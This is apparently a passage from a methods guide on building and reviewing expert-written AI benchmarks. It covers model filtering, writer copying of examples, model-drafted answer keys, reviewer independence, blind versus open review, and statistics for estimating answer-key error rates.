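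Using several models makes the filter stricter, because *s* then becomes the share of sound items that at least one of them solves. For one of its tests of factual knowledge, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that all five filtering models failed. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, started with 68,214 questions and ended with 3,466 after removing duplicates and filtering with four models in turn. If 1% of the original keys had been wrong and all of those items had survived, they would make up about a fifth of the final set. The project took its keys from sources and had people verify the questions because a model's failure doesn't show whether an item is valid.

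Checking is most efficient after the filter, when fewer items remain and a larger share of them have wrong keys. For the medical and legal benchmarks in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), experts built questions from the errors of several models. Another expert then answered each question without seeing the key, and a third reviewed any disagreement. In the example with the 95% model, checking after the filter would mean reviewing about 97 items instead of 1,000. But if the checker finds 80% of the wrong keys and rejects no sound items, 17% of the remaining items will still have wrong keys.

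The owner can also keep a random sample of the items that models solve. This makes the benchmark easier, so scores reach the top sooner, but a model's score on the unfiltered sample is much less sensitive to wrong answer keys.

### The client's examples and forms

Most owners show writers a few example items, and writers tend to copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied this in 14 language benchmarks written by crowd workers (*Don't Blame the Annotator*, 2022). The most common wording pattern in each set of instructions appeared, on average, in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the items that workers then wrote. In one benchmark about how long events last, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the test set.

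These figures alone don't prove copying, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about duration written with examples and 38% of those written without. On the other task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. Only ten students took part, but their knowledge of the field did not prevent copying.

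The study's models are now outdated. The smaller ones did much worse on items without the pattern when trained only on items with it, and the larger ones were less affected. For an expert benchmark, narrow coverage is the more lasting problem. If all three sample items about drug interactions concern blood thinners, the pharmacist may reasonably conclude that the owner wants more of those. Being paid per accepted item gives her another reason to stay close to the samples.

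Parmar and colleagues recommend building a varied pool of examples and showing each writer a different random selection. They also suggest checking for repeated patterns during writing. Adding more examples may not help by itself, since some of the benchmarks with the most examples showed the strongest copying. Varied examples take time to prepare, and writers who see different examples will probably produce less uniform items that need more editing.

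The form on which experts record their judgements matters too. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment with five layouts for labelling posts, in which the share labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59% and the share labelled hate speech from 27% to 34%. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports a related experiment in which people became slightly less likely to label posts as hateful or offensive as the task went on. An owner can give each annotator the items in a different random order, which costs almost nothing. Testing several layouts costs more, because some experts must label the same items twice or the owner must hire separate groups.

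### Labels and drafts suggested by a model

To save expert time, an owner may have a model draft the answer key and ask an expert to correct it. The questions and answers in KoBLEX, for instance, began as drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This can favour the model that wrote the draft, because any of its mistakes that the expert overlooks are then marked as correct.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions affect annotators' labels, using 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4's labels overlapped with the majority's by 40% when workers were unaided and by 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how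 the screen displayed them.

The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had helped to produce. Its answers were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from the change in the answer key. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have improved the key, since the themes are open to interpretation and the unaided workers often disagreed. But a gain that large would make any comparison with other models on the aided labels unfair.

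Using another company's model for the drafts only partly solves this. Meta's Llama scored 0.44 against the unaided labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Different models can label a task in similar ways that differ from how people label it, so an answer key drafted by one model may also favour others.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which conditions help people catch a model's errors. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, although the researchers had in fact prepared the values by hand. Participants could accept the value or mark it as wrong. The experiment varied three conditions at random:

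- Some participants had to type the correct value when they marked an error, and others did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values. People who had to type a correction accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. When the researchers used a statistical model to account for differences between participants, they found no clear difference in accuracy. The bonus had no consistent effect, and neither did the first three suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

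The kind of error affected detection far more than the terms did. Participants caught 82% of the values with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Wrong answer keys in an expert benchmark are more likely to be of this last kind, although experts should know the rules better than crowd workers do.

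Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so their results cannot show how much the suggestions changed people's judgement. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a study that did include such a comparison. Participants showed little bias when they chose between candidates unaided, but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time. Experts also respond to suggestions. The physicians in the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues changed most of their plans after seeing a model's recommendation, though changing a plan can be the right response.

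Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should mark errors and another should correct them, so that annotators don't create extra work for themselves by marking an error. The owner then has to pay two groups and, judging by the experiment, handle more false alarms. Having experts write their own answers before they see the draft is a stronger protection, but it gives up much of the saving from using a draft. In Beck's dissertation, combining model labels with checks by non-experts substantially reduced the need for experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics, lists two professional benchmarks, PRBench and ProfBench, whose experts wrote their criteria without a model, and calls the cost of such work prohibitive.

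Model-written drafts do not always save time, however. In the main experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those given GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Drafts probably save more time on a long rubric than on a short label. A benchmark owner who wants to keep using drafts can have experts answer a random tenth of the items unaided, then check whether the drafting model scores lower on those items than on the rest.

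### Experts who use a chatbot

An expert may also consult a model without telling the owner. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using chatbots. The true share is probably higher, because researchers with more experience of such studies reported it more often. In another study cited in the paper, 34% of participants recruited through the platform Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

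These figures describe crowd workers. Contracted experts know more and have more reputation to lose, but they may still use AI to do the work. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions did not forbid.

The effect on a benchmark depends on what the expert uses the chatbot for. Using it to polish a question's wording may do little harm beyond making items sound alike. Copying its answer into the key is worse, because a mistake in that answer has the same effect as one the expert overlooks in a model's draft. If the benchmark's owner keeps only items that models fail, the filter will remove many items with copied answers, since the filtering models are likely to give the same answers. In an unfiltered benchmark, these items remain and raise scores.

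Detection of chatbot use is unreliable. Researchers in the survey mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast answers, and a careful user can disguise both. Among those who had noticed chatbot use and taken precautions, about two-thirds had warned workers against it, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. An annotator can get around either measure by using a chatbot on a phone.

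For factual tasks, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest allowing some tool use and asking people to disclose it. A benchmark contract could permit help with language, forbid copying answers, and require experts to record which tool they used and for what. Experts will disclose more if doing so doesn't reduce their pay, so the benchmark's owner has to pay the full rate for some assisted work. Where the answer must be the expert's own, the owner can hold supervised sessions, but these cost more and will deter busy specialists.

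## Choosing third-party reviewers and running the review

Contract terms can bias a reviewer as easily as a writer. In the drug example, the third-party reviewer is a pharmacist from another hospital, but the owner chose him, pays him and decides whether to hire him again. He also read the answer key before he judged it.

### What "independent" can mean

People who call a reviewer independent may mean any of five things:

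- He did not write the item.
- The benchmark's owner does not employ him.
- His pay does not depend on his verdict.
- He answers the question before he sees the key.
- He trained and works in a different place from the writer.

Each condition guards against a different error. The writer of an item can't easily see what she left out. An employee of the benchmark's owner may want it released on time, and a reviewer paid only for approved items has an incentive to approve them. Someone who has seen the answer key may reason towards it, and someone from the writer's hospital probably shares her habits.

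A contracted reviewer often meets some of these conditions and fails others. The five reviewers who checked planted errors in the laboratory-protocol benchmark earned the same fee whatever they concluded. But Li and colleagues also showed them each reference correction and asked whether it restored a coherent protocol, so that judgment was not blind to the reference answers. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) used four paid undergraduates, who worked in pairs and assessed each case separately. One of the paper's authors then checked all their work and settled their disagreements, so the final decision was not independent of the project.

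The condition about training takes the most work to verify, because the owner has to ask every writer and reviewer where they trained. Employment is easy to verify but can mislead, since a freelance reviewer who hopes for another contract may depend on the owner's goodwill more than a salaried employee does.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A field experiment on pollution shows how much these terms can matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally picks and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

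- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees per audit, while plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned more.

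Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to do so. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared reports from the same firm, so the new rules changed how firms reported. The plants also cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

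Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. These safeguards did not stop the false reporting. The usual fee was also lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Similarly, a benchmark owner who pays for two minutes per item can expect some reviewers to approve items without working through them.

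The result only partly applies to benchmarks. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They also argue that the changes support one another, so an owner who adopts only the flat fee should not expect the same effect. The colleges could also check a reading with instruments, but the only check on a disputed answer key may be another expert's opinion. In that case, paying reviewers for "accuracy" would mean paying them to agree with that expert.

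The auditors in Gujarat also probably knew that their figures were false, whereas the pharmacist who lowers the dose at once believes that she is right. A reviewer who shares her belief would approve her answer key under any contract. Benchmark owners also differ from polluting plants because faulty answer keys harm an owner's reputation, but a deadline or a promised number of items can still make objections unwelcome.

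A benchmark owner can have another party pick the reviewers. For example, a university department could draw them at random from a list of qualified pharmacists, pay each a fixed fee for every item read, and have a second group answer 40 of the 200 items again. In a subfield with only four specialists, a random draw would achieve little because the owner would soon need all four.

### The review in order

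The order of the steps matters mainly because a reviewer can't forget a key once he has seen it.

The owner first matches reviewers to items by subfield. A hospital pharmacist who manages blood thinners every day should check the items about blood thinners, and someone else should check those about cancer drugs. Reviewers should also be new to the project, since someone who already knows it may read its assumptions into the items. Matching by expertise can leave more of the benchmark unreviewed. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a model sees two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one from a published paper and one with a planted flaw, and must pick the sounder one. To suit their reviewers' expertise, they generated some of the reviewed items from papers not used in the benchmark. Only 128 of the 210 reviewed items belonged to the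 benchmark, so the review covered fewer of the items that affect scores.

The reviewer then answers blind. He gets the question and materials exactly as a model would, and writes down his answer, his reasons, his confidence and any information he had to assume. Confidence is quick to record and informative. In *Tampered ML*, reviewers later judged an item valid in 90% of cases when they had been confident in their blind choice, but in only 46% when their confidence had been low. A full blind answer is impractical for a task that takes a professional seven hours, like those in GDPval. The reviewer can outline his approach instead, as Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to do.

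Next, the owner reveals the key and its *rationale*, the writer's explanation of why the key is right. Every item should have a rationale, partly because writing one can help the writer catch mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a benchmark that came out of a workshop, required contributors to write a full solution to each of their questions, which in several cases exposed a mistake and led to a corrected answer.

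The reviewer now gives separate verdicts on the question, the key and the rationale. Zhai and colleagues defined what makes each part valid in their check of Humanity's Last Exam. A question must be consistent and contain enough information for a definite answer. A key must be correct, including its units and format. A rationale must be sound and lead to the key. For the blood thinner item, a reviewer might judge the key wrong and the question incomplete because it omits the latest blood test. Repairs should start with the question, since new wording can change the right answer. The experts who repaired Humanity's Last Exam started there and corrected the key last.

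Reviewers also need an option between "approve" and "reject" for items they have doubts about. Reviewers in Ebadian and colleagues' study could call an item "ambiguous", and they did so for 27 items and called another 17 invalid. In most of these 44 cases, the reviewer agreed that the planted change altered the experiment but not that it made the experiment clearly worse.

The question's writer then answers each objection in writing. Reviewers also misread questions, and the replies can change how many questions are counted as faulty, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. A writer whose pay depends on acceptance has a reason to defend a bad question, so the reply should include a source or derivation that someone else can check.

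If a disagreement remains, an adjudicator decides. Ideally, the adjudicator is a third expert who sees the competing answers and the arguments for them without knowing which one is the official answer. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, instead sent outside experts' reports to internal experts for a final decision. Internal adjudicators can apply one standard across thousands of items, but they can also overrule outsiders without anyone noticing. If the project publishes how many objections it overruled and why, readers can judge those decisions.

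Finally, a new reviewer answers every edited item blind. For example, the pharmacist might add to her question that the laboratory can test the patient's blood within a day. This fills a gap, but it also strengthens the case for testing first, so a reader who would have accepted her key before may now reject it.

### Blind re-answering and open review compared

In *open review*, the expert sees the key and rationale from the start and says whether they are right. This is much cheaper than blind review. At $100 an hour, reviewing 200 items costs $5,000 if the expert takes 15 minutes to answer each one blind, and about $1,700 if the expert takes five minutes to read each key and rationale.

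The drawback is that readers of a finished argument miss many of its faults. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites three trials in which reviewers read manuscripts with planted errors. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found two of eight weaknesses on average, and 16% found none. In another, the typical reviewer among 203 caught about a third of the major errors, and 68% missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In the third, short training courses helped only modestly. Benchmark items are far shorter than manuscripts, so item reviewers probably do better, but they too must question an argument that someone else has completed.

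Breast cancer screening allows a more direct comparison, because two people read each X-ray. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second reader was more likely to do the same if the first decision was visible. Hiding that decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Showing it thus produced extra agreement, which kept cases from the arbitrators who settle disputes. Similarly, when a benchmark reviewer is swayed by the answer key, fewer items reach the adjudicator.

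Blind review has a different drawback, which is false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 X-rays. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers, working blind, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. In screening, further tests and later follow-up usually show whether a woman has cancer. The owner of a benchmark must pay an adjudicator to decide whether a reviewer's objection is right, and the adjudicator may be wrong.

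Ebadian and colleagues combined the two methods. Reviewers first chose the sounder experiment blind. They then saw which version had the planted flaw, along with a description of the flaw, and judged whether the item was valid.

| Blind choice | Items | Later judged valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (the key) | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Version with the planted flaw | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
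| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The reviewers' blind answers disagreed with the key or were unclear for 87 items. These included all 17 items that reviewers later called invalid, so blind answers would be a good way to pick items for closer study. But after seeing the key, the reviewers accepted 52 of the 87.

Those 52 cases have two possible explanations. The planted flaws were subtle, so a competent reviewer could easily miss one and then recognise it when someone pointed it out. Or the description may have persuaded some reviewers because it gave only the case for the key. The counts can't separate these explanations because the same reviewer made both judgements in each case. An owner could test them by showing a second reviewer an equally careful argument for each version without identifying the key. The proportions would also differ on an ordinary benchmark, since these reviewers knew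 that every pair contained a flaw and the sample favoured items that strong models had failed.

Blind re-answering can miss faults. On a question with four options, a reviewer who guesses will match the key a quarter of the time, and one who shares a misconception with the writer will match it far more often. Re-answering also can't detect a bad rationale, or bad wording if the reviewer can still work out the intended answer. Open review is better suited to these faults. At the Leipzig workshop, all contributors could eventually see one another's questions and solutions, and the discussions led to corrections of minor and major errors.

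Under the assumptions above, having reviewers answer each item blind and then review it openly takes about 20 minutes per item and costs about $6,700 for 200 items. An owner who can't afford that can have a random quarter of the items answered blind and the rest reviewed openly. If the blind reviewers find valid faults in 12% of their items and the open reviewers in 3% of theirs, the open approvals deserve little trust.

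### GPQA: experts who answer one another's questions

GPQA (2023), a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, relied on blind re-answering throughout. Its question writers had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry. After one wrote a multiple-choice question, a second expert in the same field answered it and commented, and the writer revised it. A third expert then answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question, with full web access.

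If experts choose the writer's answer, the question probably has an objective answer, and if skilled outsiders with a search engine don't, answering it takes expertise. Writers earned bonuses for both outcomes. *QuALITY* (2021), a benchmark about long texts, had used a similar scheme. It paid writers $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for each question that most checkers found clear and answered as the writer had, but that most checkers with little time to read got wrong. Such schemes discourage vague questions, but they don't protect against a misconception that is common within a field. Experts who share the writer's misconception will choose the same wrong answer, and if outsiders don't, the writer earns both bonuses.

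Experts matched the key 65% of the time on the full collection, and non-experts 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The remaining 35% of the expert answers overstate the share of bad questions, since experts also slip. The team read the comments that experts wrote after seeing the key, and found that in a quarter of the mismatches the expert described a mistake of their own. Moving those cases to the other side gives

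0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74.

The 74% figure depends on experts who changed their minds after the reveal, like the 52 reversals in *Tampered ML*. It is fair to count an arithmetic slip against the expert, but a change of mind is weaker evidence for the answer key when the expert simply found the writer's explanation convincing. The most widely used part of GPQA, the "diamond" set, includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake.

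This process can leave errors in place, as it did with one question on quantum computing. The question asked for a mathematical description of a quantum state, but the kind of description it named applies only to operations on states. The first expert admitted to a careless mistake, pointed out that a solver could have reached the answer by elimination, and said they liked the question. The second expert spotted the faulty wording and suggested a correction. But the project allowed only one revision, after the first expert's comments, so the error stayed in.

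GPQA's experts meet only some of the conditions for independence. None of them checked their own questions, and all of them answered before seeing the key. But they wrote questions for the same project and worked under the same instructions, so they were less likely than outsiders to question the project's assumptions. The non-experts earned large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, which suggests they tried hard. The same bonus would be riskier for experts. Because "correct" means matching the key, an expert who suspects that the question's writer made a common mistake would earn more by repeating it.

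The work took roughly two hours of skilled time per question: 30 minutes to write it, 15 for each of the two experts and 20 for each of the three non-experts. At about $100 an hour, the 200 drug items would cost $40,000, about half of it for the non-experts. An owner who cares more about correct answer keys than about keeping questions hard to answer by web search could spend that half on a third and fourth expert.

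### HEART-Bench: an audit with the key hidden

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HEART-Bench*, used blind re-answering differently, to audit a finished benchmark. Each of its 673 items describes a difficult situation, and the test-taker picks which of four responses a particular fictional character would give. Each character has a detailed personality and 1,000 invented memories. Three AI models drafted responses, and a team of three researchers and a senior professor chose or rewrote the best one as the correct answer. The three wrong options are responses the team had approved for other characters in the same situation.

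Four other experts, who had not helped build the benchmark, audited a random sample of 176 items, spread evenly across characters and stages of life. Three of them picked the most likely response without seeing the answer key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 items (89.2%), and two did on the other 19. The fourth expert then compared the keyed answer with the wrong options on those 19 items and upheld it every time. Peng and colleagues report that all 176 items passed unchanged.

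The blind part of the review is good evidence that experts who had not built the items could nearly always tell which of four responses belonged to the character. That is easier than deciding what the character would do. During construction, the first team's three researchers all accepted the same draft in only about a third of cases, even though every draft had been written for the right character. A benchmark owner who wanted to use the answer keys to grade free-form answers would therefore need a different audit.

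The adjudicator's step adds much less. The adjudicator was asked whether the existing key was usable, which is open review, and saw only items on which two of the three blind reviewers had already chosen that key. The adjudicator found the key usable on all 19 items, but this doesn't show that the dissenting reviewers were wrong, since an item with a usable key can have another defensible answer.

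Adjudication also could not uncover errors in the 157 unanimous items, because nobody looked at them again. If all three experts had shared a wrong idea about ten of those items, the audit would still have ended with 176 approvals. The same problem arises in *discrepancy analysis*, in which medical researchers compare two tests and use a third only on patients for whom the first two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, notes that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The most informative result for HEART-Bench is the one from before adjudication, when the experts agreed fully on 157 items and disagreed to some extent on 19.

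The last step would have been a real test if the owner had mixed the 19 disputed items with 19 of the unanimous ones, hidden the key and asked the adjudicator to name every defensible response. If the adjudicator had found a second defensible response in many of the disputed items and few of the others, the disputes would have pointed to ambiguity. If the adjudicator had rejected keys among the unanimous items, the owner would have known that agreement had hidden errors. The adjudicator would have had to review 38 items instead of 19.

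Before the audit, Peng and colleagues also had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check all 673 items with the answer key visible, and it approved every one. The same model had selected the wrong options from the available responses, so it was partly checking its own work. A check that passes every item is also hard to interpret unless it has been tested on items known to be bad.

### Records to keep and publish

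Readers can judge a review only if they know who did it and what each person saw, and benchmark papers often omit this information. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examines the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks. Half of the papers gave no criteria for choosing annotators. Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 had no demographic information about them. Five papers reported annotators' areas of expertise and three reported their education, but none reported age, gender or ethnicity.

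Many of these benchmarks relied on crowd workers, so the figures may not apply to newer expert-built ones. The figures also cover annotators in general, and a paper that describes its writers well may still describe its reviewers poorly. Still, even the word "expert" can be uninformative. The paper on OpenBookQA, a benchmark of science facts, mentions filtering by an "in-house expert" without giving that person's qualifications. The paper on BioASQ-QA, a biomedical benchmark, is a better model. It reports that the experts worked at European universities, hospitals and research institutes, and lists their research areas.

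For an expert benchmark, place of training and employer matter more than most demographic details, because they help to explain local habits. The owner can keep the following for each item:

| Record | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| A code for each writer, reviewer and adjudicator, with specialty, employer, place of training and terms of pay | Whether people with the same background give the same verdicts |
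| Each blind answer, with confidence and time spent | How often reviewers reached the key unaided |
| Verdicts on question, key and rationale, before and after the writer's reply | Which part was faulty, and whether the writer or the reviewer gave way |
| The adjudicator's decision and reasons, and whether the adjudicator knew the key | How many objections the project overruled |
| Every version of the item | Whether anyone answered the final wording blind |

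Zhai and colleagues attach much of this to the items in their revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, including the type of error, the changes and notes on the final decision. Blind answers are the easiest record to lose, because later verdicts seem to replace them. If Ebadian and colleagues had kept only the final verdicts, readers would know that reviewers accepted 166 of 210 items, but not that they had picked the key unaided on only 123.

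The benchmark's owner cannot always publish all these records. In a small field, a reviewer's specialty and employer may identify them, and they may then hesitate to criticise a colleague's item. Records that quote questions and keys can also end up in the training data of the models the benchmark is meant to test. In both cases the owner can publish totals for each stage of the review, grouped by specialty and type of employer, and give the full records to outside auditors who agree to keep them private.

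## What agreement and error counts from a few reviewers can show

After the drug benchmark has been reviewed, its owner can count how often two reviewers agreed, how many faults each found, and how many items nobody objected to. With only two or three reviewers, these counts are weaker evidence of quality than they look.

### Agreement and kappa

Suppose two pharmacists review the same 100 drug items:

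| | Second pharmacist approves | Second pharmacist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist approves | 90 | 4 |
| First pharmacist rejects | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92% of the items, which sounds reassuring. But each of them approves 94 items, and two people who approved 94% of items at random would agree almost as often:

0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 ≈ 0.887.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

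κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29,

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is low because the pharmacists mostly agree on approvals, which are common. Of the ten items that at least one of them rejected, they agreed on two. If they had both approved 46 items and both rejected 46, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. By the same formula, the 77.5% agreement among HealthBench's physicians is a kappa of about 0.36.

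Kappa is unstable when rejections are rare. If one pharmacist changed one verdict to join the other in a rejection, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. That would move agreement from "fair" to "moderate" on one common scale, and out of "poor" (anything below 0.40) on another. Klie and colleagues point out that such scales have no theoretical foundation. Publishing the table of counts is more informative.

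A high kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are right, either, since pharmacists who share a habit will approve the same faulty keys.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen items and finds no errors. If 5% of all items were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An error rate much above 5% is therefore unlikely, but 3% or 4% is quite possible. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. The limit is slightly lower when the sample is a large part of the benchmark. For a sample of 60 from the 200 drug items, it is eight wrong items in the full set, or 4%.

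In the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues examined, the median sample for estimating an error rate was 200 items, and none of the papers justified its sample size statistically. At an error rate of 6%, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. The owner of the drug benchmark should therefore check all 200 of its items.

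Checking every example removes sampling error but not the reviewer's own mistakes. TACRED's creators inspected 300 examples from the dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations, and estimated that 6.7% had errors. Other researchers later inspected every example and found errors in 23.9%. If the 300 examples were a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 10%, so sample size can't explain the gap, although Klie and colleagues cite this case to show the need for larger samples. The two teams must have differed mainly in which errors they noticed or what they counted as an error.

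### Correcting for missed errors

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags. If a reviewer flags 5% of all items, catches half of the flawed ones and never flags a sound one, the true error rate is 5% / 0.5 = 10%. The same correction applies to the clean sample of 60, because its 5% limit covers only errors the reviewer can detect. The limit on all errors is about 10% if the detection rate is one half, and about 25% if it is one fifth.

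If a reviewer's detection rate is unknown, finding no errors puts no upper limit on how many there are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches this conclusion about an AI judge that recognised roughly a fifth of the error patterns in the work of automated transaction agents. When that judge finds no errors, separate human data are needed to estimate how many it missed.

Reviewers also object to sound items. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction for both kinds of mistake, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which can be written as

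true error rate = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*),

where *p* is the share of items flagged, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. With *p* at 5% and *d* at 50%, a false-alarm rate of just 2% lowers the estimate from 10% to about 6%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero. If a reviewer flags 15% of flawed items and 5% of sound ones, the denominator is 0.10, so each extra percentage point of flagged items raises the estimated share of flawed items by ten points.

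The correction also assumes that the reviewer performs as well on the benchmark as in the test that measured *d* and *f*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. An AI classifier judged whether the two comments in each pair made a similar point. In a test set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. But the test set had no pairs of two human-written comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the same rates hold for those pairs plausible but untested. Similarly, a detection rate measured on blood thinners may not hold for cancer drugs.

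### Planting errors to measure detection

The owner can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting known errors in some items and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. If the same reviewer flags 5% of the unaltered items and raises no false alarms, the error rate after correcting for missed errors is about 8%, with a range of 6% to 13% from the uncertainty in the detection rate. Chance variation in the 5% would widen that range. Narrowing the interval for the detection rate to ten percentage points either way would take about 90 planted errors, which is impractical for a benchmark of 200 items.

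Expert reviewers can find far fewer than 60% of planted errors, as they did in trials with journal manuscripts. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors planted in each of three papers. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, so reviewers differed widely. A benchmark owner should measure each reviewer's detection rate rather than rely on an average from elsewhere.

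The result also depends on which errors the owner plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. A first set of errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them. In the final set, which included deleted passages as well as altered ones, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement about whether a paper had reported all its measures. If expert reviewers also tend to miss omissions, this matters a great deal for benchmarks such as BIXBench, where most of the problems that experts fixed were missing information.

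Litvak considered adjusting the count of each type of error by that type's detection rate. If systems catch 10% of one type, each catch represents ten errors. This works only for types that someone catches at least occasionally, because zero catches multiplied by any number is still zero.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on answers that a model had drawn from a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. For the kinds that an AI judge had to catch, the system held back 70% to 90% of the altered answers, but it held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. Even the 70% to 90% overstates how well the system detected planted errors, because it had already held back a third or more of the same answers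 before they were altered. If the researchers had not tested the unaltered answers, they would have mistaken the system's strictness for an ability to catch errors.

The benchmark's own history is a better source of test errors. The owner can restore the original wording of items that experts have already repaired, mix them with sound items and give the set to a reviewer who has seen neither version. These errors are realistic, but somebody has already noticed them, so the test will probably overstate how well the reviewer finds errors that nobody has noticed yet.

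### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

Two reviewers' lists of errors can also give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose that one pharmacist finds 20 faulty items and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second pharmacist found half of the first one's 20 errors. If that is her detection rate for all errors, her 15 are half of the total, so there are about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

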